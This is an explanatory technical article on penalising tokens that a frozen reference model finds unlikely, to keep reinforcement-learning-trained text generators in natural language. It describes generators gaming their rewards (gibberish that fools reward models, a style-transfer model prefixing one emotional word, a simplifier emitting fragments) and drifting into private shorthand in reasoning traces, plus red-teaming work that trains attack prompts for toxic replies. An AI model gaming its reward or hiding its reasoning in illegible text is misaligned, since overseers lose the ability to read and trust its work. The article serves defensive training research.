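# Penalising tokens that a reference model finds unlikely, to keep a fine-tuned text generator in natural language

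## Why a generator trained on a reward drifts from natural language

A low-probability-token penalty is a term that developers can subtract from the reward while they fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, to keep the model's text in natural language. Reinforcement learning trains the model to raise its reward, and the model can sometimes do so with text that no longer reads like anything a person would write. To counter this, a second language model with fixed weights assigns a probability to every token of the output. A program counts the tokens whose probability is very low and reduces the reward once the count passes a set tolerance. The penalty appears to have no standard published form. It combines familiar parts, and most of the difficulty is in choosing their settings.

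Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. To write, it draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*).

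### The training loop

Pre-training fits these probabilities to a very large body of existing text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts them towards a different goal. Lambert describes the usual loop in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The generator, which the literature calls the policy, takes a prompt from a dataset and samples a response. A scoring rule gives the response a number, the task reward. An optimiser then changes the generator's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The reward normally covers the whole response, so 500 tokens of text may receive a single number.

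The scoring rule depends on the training method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it is a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), it is usually a program that checks a definite result, such as the final answer to a maths problem.

When the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces whatever wording the correct responses use. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose it samples four responses to an arithmetic problem, two correct with a reward of 1 and two wrong with a reward of 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct responses end up with +1 and the wrong ones with −1.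 If one correct response reasons in clean English and the other in a clipped private shorthand, the update makes both wordings more likely. It also makes the wording of a wrong response less likely, even if that response is beautifully written.

### When wording costs nothing

An update that rewards only the right answer neither favours nor discourages shorthand. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse this for models that write a reasoning trace before they answer. The expected reward is the probability of the right answer, summed over every trace that might lead to it, so two generators with wholly different traces earn the same reward if they are right equally often. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce written examples. Every token of the example trace is a target, and a departure from it raises the loss. Sullivan and Koller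 prove that outcome-only reward permits unlimited language drift, meaning movement away from ordinary human language in form or meaning, and that supervised fine-tuning does not.

The researchers distinguish between permitting drift and causing it, and guess that drift occurs when a model has to discover behaviour it did not already have. To test this, they trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They trained each model with reinforcement learning and, separately, with supervised training, using five random seeds for each method. They then cut each reasoning trace short at various points and had three other models predict, without the question, which answer the trace was heading for. For Llama and Gemma, the predicting models did worse on traces from reinforcement learning than on traces from supervised training. For Qwen, there was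 almost no difference.

Qwen could also already do much of the task. Before any training, it submitted a right answer about 61% of the time, counting cases where it answered correctly and then went on to write new questions, compared with about 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after answering. This fits their hypothesis, but the evidence comes from one dataset and three small models, and it uses legibility to other models as a proxy for legibility to people. Llama and Gemma runs from different seeds were also worse at following one another's traces than their supervised counterparts were, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction.

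The drift in these small models was mild. In one problem, grooming a dog costs $100 before a discount. The Llama model trained by reinforcement learning wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" and went on to the correct answer. The sentence is good English, but "the cost of the dog" here stands for the cost of grooming it, which is not what the phrase ordinarily means.

Larger models have produced stranger examples. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of internal reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, which came to light during an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It contains stray quotation marks and the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", then becomes intelligible again with "Now final code steps". They also give a milder example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which in plain English means "Only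 owners can merge". One fragment doesn't show how common such text is, and attributing it to reward training is an inference from theory and the small-model results.

A reward that does depend on wording can make matters worse. A learned reward model only approximates human preference, and a generator that maximises only its score may exploit its errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for such errors. By training against a leading reward model, they obtained gibberish with mean scores of 33.64 and 43.78 in two variants, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48. Sullivan and Koller set reward exploitation aside and study only drift that stays internally coherent, but a developer who wants readable output has to worry about both.

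### Scoring text with a reference model

One automatic check on such text is to compute how probable it is under another language model, called the reference model. This model's weights stay frozen throughout training, and it only assigns probabilities to the tokens the generator has written. In RLHF, it is often the supervised model from which training began, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It is already available because RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which penalises the generator for moving away from the reference model's distribution.

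Scoring a text takes much less work than writing one. A model needs 200 sequential steps to write 200 tokens, because each token depends on those before it, but the reference model can score 200 existing tokens in a single forward pass (one run of the text through the network). That pass computes a next-token distribution at every position from only the tokens to its left, and a program reads off the probability of the token that actually came next. Scoring involves no sampling, so the same text in the same context always gets the same score, apart from small numerical differences. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, describes an RLHF loop in which the generator writes a completion and the frozen initial model computes log-probabilities on the same text.

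Raw probabilities are awkward to work with, since the product over a long text becomes vanishingly small. The usual substitute is surprisal, minus the natural logarithm of a token's probability. For a prompt $x$, an output with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and reference probabilities $q$, the surprisal of token $t$ is

$$s_t = -\ln q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Surprisal, measured here in nats, is 0 for a token with probability 1, 2.3 for one with probability 0.1, and 6.9 for one with probability 0.001. Each tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3 nats, and multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding surprisals. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) scores sentences by adding log probabilities, which are surprisals with the opposite sign.

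Perplexity condenses a text into one figure. It is the exponential of the average surprisal:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right).$$

If every token in a text had probability 1/10, the perplexity would be 10, so we can read perplexity as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty at each step.

This example compares the sentence "The train leaves at noon." with a version that contains a stray word, "The train leaves velvet at noon." Each word and the full stop count as one token. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the totals are calculated from unrounded surprisals.

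| Token | Probability, plain sentence | Surprisal | Probability, with "velvet" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| train | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| leaves | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| velvet | – | – | 0.00001 | 11.51 |
| at | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| noon | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Total | | 13.63 | | 26.44 |
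| Average per token | | 2.27 | | 3.78 |
| Perplexity | | 9.7 | | 43.7 |

The single word "velvet" more than quadrupled the perplexity. It added 12.8 nats, of which 11.5 come from "velvet" itself and the rest from the words after it, which are slightly less likely because their context is now odd. Ordinary prose also contains many unlikely tokens. In the plain sentence, "train" had only one chance in a hundred because many nouns can follow "The" at the start of a text.

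### What a reference probability measures

A reference probability is one model's estimate of how likely a token is to come next in a given context. Aboulalaâ writes of the probabilities of the language itself that "High probability therefore means typical, not correct", and the same applies to any model that approximates them.

The probability a language model gives a sentence perhaps tracks grammar more closely than anything else, but only loosely. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". They explain that a sentence's probability reflects its message as well as its form, and people seldom write about several moons. When they used probability to separate a pooled set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the score never rose above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.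 When they compared pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, the models gave a higher probability to the grammatical one about 80% of the time. Probability therefore carries information about form, mixed with information about how unusual the content is. A generator that produces unusual content will look somewhat unnatural by this measure even if its grammar is correct.

Text that a model finds highly probable can still be poor writing. Aboulalaâ notes that beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence as a whole, tends to produce short, bland or repetitive text in open-ended writing. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) analyses human ratings in which beam search received the lowest mean of the generation methods compared, 2.00 on a five-point scale, against 3.26 for human writing. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*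 (2026) gives weak evidence of a similar pattern in fiction, where continuations that relied most heavily on their context were rated slightly worse, with an average correlation of about −0.1.

The penalty can also miss unclear writing. Every word in the sentence about the cost of the dog is likely, so the penalty would probably be small even though the sentence misleads its reader.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with and without differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model can memorise about individual records. The private models often wrote text of lower perplexity, but the ordinary model scored higher on factual accuracy. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for the task of copying a string of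 bits. If a transformer of a common type copies some string with near-certainty at every length, it must copy some other strings wrongly, even though the average surprisal of the correct copy is close to zero. They tested this with a row of 0s and the same row ending in a 1. As the rows grew longer, the model's chance of copying the final 1 collapsed. The perplexities of the two rows still converged, because a single bad token hardly changes an average over a long text.

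## Counting the tokens the reference model finds unlikely

Since an average over a long text can hide a few very unlikely tokens, the penalty counts those tokens one by one. Before training, the developer fixes a threshold, a tolerance and a penalty weight. A program then takes these steps for each output:

1. Run the reference model once over the prompt and the output, and read off the probability of each output token.
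2. Mark every output token whose probability is below the threshold.
3. Count the marked tokens to get the low-probability count.
4. Subtract the tolerance from the count.
5. If the result is negative, replace it with zero.
6. Multiply by the penalty weight and subtract the product from the task reward.

With $\tau$ for the threshold, the count for an output $y$ is

$$C(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\,q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) < \tau\,\right],$$

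where the bracketed term equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. With $k$ for the tolerance and $w$ for the penalty weight,

$$\text{penalty}(y) = w \cdot \max\bigl(0,\; C(y) - k\bigr).$$

In an illustrative case, the threshold is a probability of 0.001 (a surprisal of 6.91 nats), the tolerance is 2 tokens and the weight is 0.2. If 5 tokens in a 50-token output fall below the threshold, the count exceeds the tolerance by 3, so the penalty is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and a task reward of 1 becomes 0.4. A count of 7 would cancel the reward. A count of 8 would leave a correct answer with −0.2, which is less than a wrong answer in clean English would get if wrong answers earn 0.

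Step 5 prevents the penalty from turning into a bonus. Without it, an output with no unlikely tokens would gain 0.4, and training would favour avoiding unusual words altogether.

The tolerance allows for the unlikely tokens that appear in ordinary prose, and even in text sampled from the reference model. If, for example, the tokens below the threshold together hold 4% of the probability at each position, a 50-token sample will contain two of them on average. Many unlikely tokens are harmless. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), an analysis of models' reasoning traces, frequent low-probability tokens include "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", at points where several other words would have worked as well.

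### Two texts with the same perplexity

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that two texts each have 50 tokens. In text A, every token has a surprisal of 2.5 nats (a probability of about 0.08). In text B, 45 tokens have a surprisal of 1.5 nats (a probability of about 0.22), and the other five have 11.5 nats, about as much as "velvet" in the sentence about the train. Both texts have a total surprisal of 125 nats, so both average 2.5 nats per token and have a perplexity of about 12.2, but the low-probability count is 0 for text A and 5 for text B.

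In text B, the 45 predictable tokens offset the five odd ones, and more predictable text would offset them further. If the generator added another 450 tokens at 1.5 nats each, the perplexity of text B would drop to about 5, well below that of text A, but the count of unlikely tokens would still be five.

Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020) describe a real case of this kind in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*. They trained a generator for style transfer (rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content), in this case turning negative reviews into positive ones and the reverse. Without a fluency reward, the generator learned to put one strongly emotional word at the front of a review and leave the rest almost unchanged. A classifier labelled 95.2% of the outputs as being in the target style, but only 58.4% after the researchers deleted the first word. These outputs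 even had a lower perplexity than those from an earlier stage of training, 353 against 392.

Liu and colleagues concluded that perplexity was "not sensitive enough to this local feature". They added a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the generator's sentences from real ones. With the discriminator added, deleting the first word lowered accuracy only from 94.2% to 88.2%. They didn't try counting unlikely tokens, and it might not have helped, since a common emotional word can easily stay above the probability threshold.

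The same averaging problem occurs with other token-level quantities. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes it for the gap between the probabilities that the sampling software and the training software compute for the same token. One token may have a probability above 0.4 in the first and 0.01 in the second, while the rest of the sequence differs by about 0.001 on average. The developers found that such tokens often triggered a collapse in training and that averaging over the many normal tokens could hide them, so they filter token by token. In a related result, *Filtered Reasoning Score* reports that a measure of a model's confidence in its reasoning gave the strongest signal when it used only the least likely 5–15% of tokens, and that including more of the likely tokens weakened the signal.

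### Four ways to charge for unlikely text

A count is one of several shapes a penalty can take. The simplest alternative uses average log-likelihood, which is the average surprisal with its sign reversed. Another adds up the surprisal above the threshold:

$$E(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\bigl(0,\; s_t - s^{*}\bigr), \qquad s^{*} = -\ln \tau.$$

For text B this is 5 × (11.5 − 6.91) = 22.95 nats. A fourth option is to slide a fixed-length window along the text and penalise the window with the highest average surprisal. The table shows each measure for the two texts, before any tolerance or weight.

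| Shape | Text A | Text B | What it charges for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | −2.5 | −2.5 | The surprisal of every token, ordinary ones included | A few very unlikely tokens among many likely ones |
| Plain count | 0 | 5 | Each token below the threshold, equally | How far below the threshold a token falls |
| Summed surprisal above the threshold | 0 | 22.95 | How far each token falls below the threshold | Text in which many tokens stop just short of the threshold |
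| Worst window of 10 tokens | 2.5 | 2.5 to 6.5 | The least likely passage | Odd tokens spread thinly, and everything outside that passage |

The main argument for the summed version is that its penalty doesn't jump at the threshold. Under a plain count, a token with probability 0.00101 gets no penalty, while one with probability 0.00099 gets the same penalty as "velvet". If the five odd tokens in text B each had a surprisal of 7 nats, the count would still be 5, but the summed penalty would fall from 22.95 nats to 0.45. The sum therefore rewards a generator for moving an odd word part of the way back towards ordinary usage, even when the count stays the same.

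However, the sum doesn't limit how much a single token can add to the penalty, whereas the count does. A token with a surprisal of 30 nats would add 23.09 to the sum, slightly more than all five odd tokens in text B. The sum would penalise it about thirty times as much as a word at 7.7 nats, but the token might be a surname or a typing error, which a reader would probably not find thirty times as disturbing.

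Both depend on where the threshold is set. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) defines one of its diagnostics, the "low-confidence ratio", as the share of tokens with a log-probability below −2, which is a probability below about 0.135. At that threshold, all 50 of text A's tokens would count as unlikely but only five of text B's, so the ranking of the two texts would reverse.

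Window scores come from work on attacks, where someone hides a string of strange tokens inside an ordinary prompt. One filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) cuts the prompt into contiguous chunks and flags it if any chunk has high perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested several window lengths and got the best balance between detected attacks and false alarms with 20 tokens. It also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can set off false alarms because their perplexity is naturally high; this problem affects all four shapes.

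A window works well when the odd tokens are close together. If the five in text B are adjacent, the worst ten-token window contains all of them and averages 6.5 nats, a perplexity of about 665. If they are spaced ten tokens apart, each window contains only one and averages (11.5 + 9 × 1.5) / 10 = 2.5 nats, so text B gets the same score as text A, although the count of odd tokens is still 5.

A count penalises long outputs more than short ones of the same quality. Suppose an ordinary text contains one unlikely token in every 50. Under the settings above, a 50-token output has a count of 1 and receives no penalty, while a 500-token output of the same quality has a count of 10 and receives a penalty of 1.6. Setting the tolerance as a share of the length removes this difference. At 4%, the short output may contain two unlikely tokens and the long one 20. But the long output could then put all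 20 in one paragraph without penalty, and a window would be a better check against that.

The length problem has appeared in training experiments with a different penalty, the one on repetitive reasoning in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026). The basic version of that penalty compared each sentence with all earlier ones and increased for every pair whose similarity exceeded a threshold. Among sequences longer than 500 tokens, 71.14% received a heavier penalty from this version than from the revised one, compared with 20.54% of all penalised sequences. According to the paper, such accumulation can make the reward fluctuate widely during training. The number of sentence pairs grows roughly with the square of the length, while a token count grows in proportion to length, so counting tokens should cause a milder form of the problem.

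None of the four shapes catches fluent repetition well, because a repeated phrase soon becomes highly predictable. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) shows this on synthetic token streams, using a monitor that compares each token's log-probability with the model's own uncertainty. The monitor detected a confident repetition loop 42% of the time and raised a false alarm on 63% of healthy streams.

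### Likelihood as a reward in earlier work

Rewarding a generator for text that is likely under a separate language model is an idea at least ten years old. In *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, Xia, He and colleagues (2016) used one model to translate a sentence from English to French and another to translate the result back, and did the same starting from French. To encourage natural-sounding text, one reward was the log-likelihood of the intermediate translation under a fixed language model, with a weight of 0.005. The other reward, with a weight of 0.995, measured how well the return translation recovered the original sentence. With a tenth of the usual bilingual data, the French-to-English score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 22.27 to 27.50. This gain came from the method as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the language-model reward contributed.

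Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on simple sentences and rewarded their generator with the exponential of the average log-probability, which is 1 divided by the perplexity and so lies between 0 and 1. Similar rewards soon appeared in style transfer. *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) divided the log-probability of a sentence by its length, and Liu and colleagues subtracted the perplexity of the output from that of the source sentence. *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (2020) rewarded a question generator with negative perplexity.

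These formulas differ in how steeply the reward falls as text becomes less likely, but for a given source sentence, each depends only on the output's average surprisal, so all of them would give text A and text B the same reward. A sentence-shortening system in *Efficient Unsupervised Sentence Compression by Fine-tuning Transformers with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also averages over tokens, but its scores come from a masked language model, which uses the words on both sides of each position.

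Two groups scored tokens individually. In *A Hierarchical Reinforced Sequence Operation Method for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2019) edited a sentence one word at a time and gave each new word a reward equal to its probability given the rest of the sentence. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022) gave every generated token a fluency reward equal to its probability given the tokens before it.

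Both used the probability itself rather than its logarithm, which makes a large difference for very unlikely tokens. Replacing a token of probability 0.001 with one of 0.00001 lowers the reward by less than 0.001, while replacing one of 0.9 with one of 0.5 lowers it by 0.4. The average reward per token would be about 0.08 for text A and 0.20 for text B, so text B would score higher despite its five bizarre tokens. Raw probability mostly rewards predictable words and is barely affected by the tokens that a low-probability count is meant to find.

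Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, came closer to a penalty with a tolerance. Their generator rewrites news paragraphs in simpler language. Without a fluency reward, it raised its simplicity score by producing short fragments and extra full stops, such as "3,000 days on. The of..". Part of their remedy is a score based on average log-likelihood. A rewrite gets the full score of 1 if its average is at least as high as the original paragraph's. Below that, the score falls in a straight line to zero when the average is 1.3 lower, a value the researchers set using pairs of human-written paragraphs.

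As with the counted penalty, a rewrite that is natural enough is not penalised, and a more natural one gets no extra reward. But Laban and colleagues apply a single cutoff to the average over the whole paragraph, while the counted penalty applies one cutoff to each token and another to the total. If text A were the original and text B the rewrite, their method would give it the full score of 1.

### The closest published rules

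No paper found so far trains a generator with the whole formula, which counts unlikely tokens under a frozen reference model and includes a tolerance and a weight. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model of the same name, describes the nearest published rule. During reinforcement learning, the model's developers reject any output containing at least one token that is both rare and unlikely under the generator. They treat a token as rare if its number in the vocabulary is above 100,000, since the tokeniser gives higher numbers to rarer tokens, and as unlikely if the generator gave it a log-probability below −ln(128,256) − 2. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so this cutoff is 2 nats below the log-probability each token would have if all were equally likely. That is a surprisal of about 13.8 nats, or a probability of roughly one in a million.

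In effect, this rule sets the tolerance at zero, so a single flagged token leads to rejection instead of a graded penalty. The developers noticed that gibberish became less common early in training but could increase later, when some outputs containing it succeeded and training reinforced them. They found that the rule stopped this increase and worked better than detectors based only on log-probability and position.

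The rule in *CWM*, however, uses the generator's own probabilities, so it is suited to catching tokens that the generator samples by accident from the tail of its distribution. If training has taught the generator a private shorthand, the generator will give that shorthand a high probability, and the rule will not catch it. A frozen reference model would still give it a low probability.

The developers of ZAYA1-8B, another reasoning model, tried the same heuristic and were less satisfied with it. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a good indicator in practice but "a somewhat arbitrary hard threshold", and not precise or sensitive enough for zeroing rewards or excluding tokens from the training loss. CWM's developers had tuned their cutoffs for high precision, which may explain some of the disagreement.

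The gibberish in ZAYA1-8B was usually brief. For example, a Tibetan character appeared in the middle of coherent reasoning, and the text after it mostly continued as if it weren't there. Where gibberish appeared, the most probable token was typically a sensible continuation, often "the", and the top three tokens together had a median probability of 0.7. The remaining probability was spread over a great many unlikely tokens, and the generator occasionally sampled one.

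Min-p sampling is a simpler remedy for such accidents than a penalty. It removes tokens of extremely low probability before the next token is drawn. In the most degraded version of ZAYA1-8B that the developers tested, it reduced the share of flagged responses from 19.9% to 0.1%. It can't remove wording that the generator has become likely to produce, for the same reason that the CWM rule can't detect it.

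The CWM rule ignores unlikely tokens unless they are rare in general. SLOR, a fluency score that *Iterative Edit-Based Unsupervised Sentence Simplification* (2020) uses to choose between candidate rewrites, makes the opposite adjustment. It takes the log-probability of a sentence, subtracts the log-probabilities its words would have from their overall frequency alone, and divides by the sentence's length. A common word in an unsuitable place therefore lowers the score more than a rare word in a suitable place. The CWM rule is better for catching stray characters from another script. SLOR is closer to what a developer needs to catch shorthand built from ordinary words, such as "Merge is owner-gated", although neither paper tests it for that purpose.

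A graded penalty on a count has worked in reinforcement learning when the count covers a fixed list of words. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty meant to stop the model from thinking aloud in its direct answers. It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks in three tiers as the number of markers such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" rises. The penalty applies only to tasks where such words have no legitimate place in the output. Near the end of training, the average response to a maths problem contained 0.6 of these markers, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty.

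The rate per 1,000 characters fell much less, from 0.75 to 0.21. Together, these figures imply that responses averaged very roughly 2,900 characters with the penalty and 9,700 without it, so much of the drop in the count probably came from shorter responses.

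## Choosing the reference model and the context it sees

Whether a token counts as unlikely depends on the model that supplies the probability. After the words "The patient developed", a model trained on medical notes might give "tachycardia" a probability of 0.01, while one trained on children's stories might give it 0.000001 (both figures are illustrative). With a threshold of 0.001, the word would count as unlikely only under the second model. The probability also depends on the text before the token, so a developer has to choose both a reference model and the text it is given.

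The easiest choice is the checkpoint the generator's training starts from, since the KL penalty usually needs it anyway. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint used as a reference contributes fluency, instruction-following and a prior over reasonable responses. The starting checkpoint also shares the generator's vocabulary and conversation format. Its main drawback is that the penalty will do little or nothing to discourage any odd habits the checkpoint already has.

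DeepSeek's reasoning models show how much checkpoints can differ in this respect. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one reasoning trace. The paper suggests that this might be because the base model's training data was mostly in those two languages. That base model would probably assign a higher probability to switching between them than a model trained only on English would. For the later model, R1, the developers began by fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. A checkpoint saved after that step would probably be a stricter reference.

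A base model, which has had no instruction tuning, covers a wider range of human writing than a tuned model. Instruction tuning tends to concentrate probability on an assistant's usual phrasing, so a tuned reference may penalise blunt or idiosyncratic prose that a base model would not. But a base model was also trained on spam, keyword lists and broken web pages, so it may fail to penalise text that resembles them.

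If the generator works in a narrow domain, the developer can train a reference model on text from that domain. An early controlled experiment compared such reference models with a general one.

### The translation game

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built a game for two translation models. The first receives a French sentence and writes an English one. The second reads only the English and translates it into German. Both models had already been trained to translate using transcribed talks, so the messages between them started out as English.

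The researchers then trained the pair on image captions. The first model's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German caption, and the second learned directly from that caption. This reward did not require the message to stay in English. The images also had English captions written by humans, so the researchers could measure drift with BLEU, the overlap score used for translations.

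In some runs, they added the log-likelihood of the English message under a frozen language model:

$$R = \ln p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{English}) + \beta \ln p_{LM}(\text{English}),$$

where $p_B$ is the second translator's probability and $\beta$ sets the weight of the language model. They tried a model trained on WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles), two trained on collections of image captions, and one trained on all three datasets. Some runs also had a grounding reward, which came from a model that scores how well a caption matches an image.

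Before training on captions, the pair scored 27.18 for English and 16.30 for German. The table gives the scores afterwards, averaged over three runs.

| Language model in the reward | English | German | English, with grounding | German, with grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.38 | 24.51 | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| WikiText-103 | 21.63 | 26.88 | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| MS COCO captions | 25.05 | 27.66 | 26.24 | 27.86 |
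| Flickr30k captions | 24.85 | 27.60 | 25.99 | 27.82 |
| All three | 23.60 | 27.67 | 24.75 | 28.08 |

Training on the task alone lowered the English BLEU score by 14.8 points. Adding a reference model trained on WikiText recovered about 60% of that loss, and one trained on MS COCO recovered about 86%. The model trained on all three datasets did slightly worse than either caption model despite seeing more text, although the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. A close match to the domain seems to have mattered more than the amount of data. However, BLEU compares the messages with human captions, so a caption model can raise the score by teaching caption style as well as by keeping the English natural.

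The language model also improved the German translations, so making the text more natural didn't hurt task performance in this game. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reports the same kind of drift in a later version of the game, where one pair of agents gained 11.32 points in German and lost 10.2 in English.

The language-model reward had side effects. Training on the task alone had made common words too rare, but adding the language-model reward made the most frequent tokens too frequent. Across the development captions, the number of different tokens fell from 2,867 before training to 2,438, compared with 3,046 in the human captions. Quotation marks, which are common in many language-modelling datasets but rare in these captions, appeared at the ends of sentences where they had no function. Adding the grounding reward brought token frequencies closest to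 those of the original model.

Some content words disappeared too. One French caption describes an old man in a black jacket, and the message became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by stray quotation marks. On a separate set of talks, the model's English contained 32% of the adjectives in the human translation after training on the task alone, and 21% with the language model added. Part of the loss may come from the reward, which adds up log-probabilities without dividing by length, so leaving out a word usually raises it. A count with a tolerance should create less pressure to drop words, because "black" adds no penalty as long as it stays above the threshold, but Lee and colleagues didn't test such a count.

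They tried giving the language-model reward word by word instead of once per sentence, and the results were worse. They guess that the model optimised the frequent language-model reward at the expense of the task reward, which arrived only at the end. Penalising each unlikely token at its own position may cause the same problem, but the evidence is weak because the result is reported in a footnote without figures.

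### Scoring with the model under test

In red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave, the reference may be chosen because it is the model under attack. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained an attacking model to continue ordinary Reddit conversations so that a second, frozen model would give toxic replies. The reward combined the toxicity of the reply, the toxicity of the attack and reply together, and the average log-probability of the attack under the frozen model, given the conversation so far.

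The model under test therefore served as the reference, and the training favoured attacks that this model might have generated. Such attacks are more likely than gibberish to arise in normal use, and a perplexity filter is less likely to catch them. For this purpose, the developer wants the tested model's probabilities, even where they differ from human judgements of good English.

With GPT-2 in both roles, the attacks had an average surprisal of 3.10 nats per token, almost the same as the 3.08 for untrained GPT-2's continuations. Without the likelihood term, average surprisal rose to 3.97, raising perplexity from about 22 to 53, but the share of toxic responses also rose, from 33% to 75%. Unlike in the translation game, the constraint cut task success by more than half. These figures come from a single training run for each setting.

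The choice of reference also affected how natural the attacks appeared. Hardy and colleagues used Llama-3.1 8B, a much larger model, to score the attacks trained against GPT-2, and compared them with attack prompts written by people. Under GPT-2, the trained attacks were far more likely than the human ones (3.10 nats per token against 4.45). Under Llama, the two were about equal (4.94 against 4.90). The training may have fitted peculiarities of GPT-2's probabilities, and small reference models can be easier to exploit. Part of the gap may also reflect GPT-2's weaker writing, which can't be ruled out without a Llama score for untrained GPT-2 text.

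A developer can reduce the dependence on one model by using several. If a token is penalised only when every reference scores it below the threshold, adding a medical reference can prevent a penalty for "tachycardia", while "velvet" in the sentence about the train is still penalised. If a token is penalised when any reference scores it below the threshold, the generator has to satisfy all of them, which should be harder to exploit but will produce more false alarms. Each additional reference needs its own forward pass. The model that Lee and colleagues trained on three datasets needs only one, but it averages over domains, so a developer can't apply either rule with it.

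### What the reference reads before each token

The formula for the low-probability count conditions each token on the prompt $x$ and the output so far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual KL estimate in the same form, with the generator and the reference model conditioned on the same prompt. A KL penalty compares the two models' distributions, so both must be conditioned on the same context. Because the count uses only the reference model's distribution, the developer can change the context that model sees.

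Suppose the prompt is "When does the train leave? Use the word velvet in your answer." If the reference model's context includes this instruction, the probability it assigns to "velvet" might rise from 0.00001 to 0.2 (illustrative numbers), so the word is no longer penalised. This is right if the user wanted the word, but it is a problem if the training prompts happen to invite strange text, or if another model writes them, because an instruction to write oddly makes odd text likely.

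Removing the whole prompt causes worse problems. "Ouagadougou" is a very likely answer to a question about the capital of Burkina Faso but a very unlikely way to begin a text. Without the question, the reference model would give low probability to correct answers, technical terms from the prompt and perhaps the opening of every reply in French. A sensible compromise is to include the question but leave out instructions about style. This is easy when the developer builds prompts from a template, but much harder when users write them freely.

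Required formatting needs similar care, because many training prompts ask for tags around the reasoning or the answer, and a reference model whose context omits this request may assign the tags very low probability. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with a method that shortens reasoning by discounting the reward for each token. When the discount covered the whole response, accuracy on school maths problems fell by about 0.5 to 1.0%, partly because the model sometimes dropped tags that the answer checker needed. The researchers then applied the discount only to tokens inside the reasoning. A count of low-probability tokens can exclude required tags in the same way.

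In the translation game, the language model was given the English message but not the French sentence, so its scores could reflect whether the message resembled English but not whether the translation was correct. One of the trained models used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development examples whose human caption contained "child". To a reference model without the source, "a punk" may be a fairly ordinary phrase. A bilingual reference model given "un enfant" would probably assign "punk" a much lower probability, so a fuller context can help catch some losses of meaning as well as odd wording.

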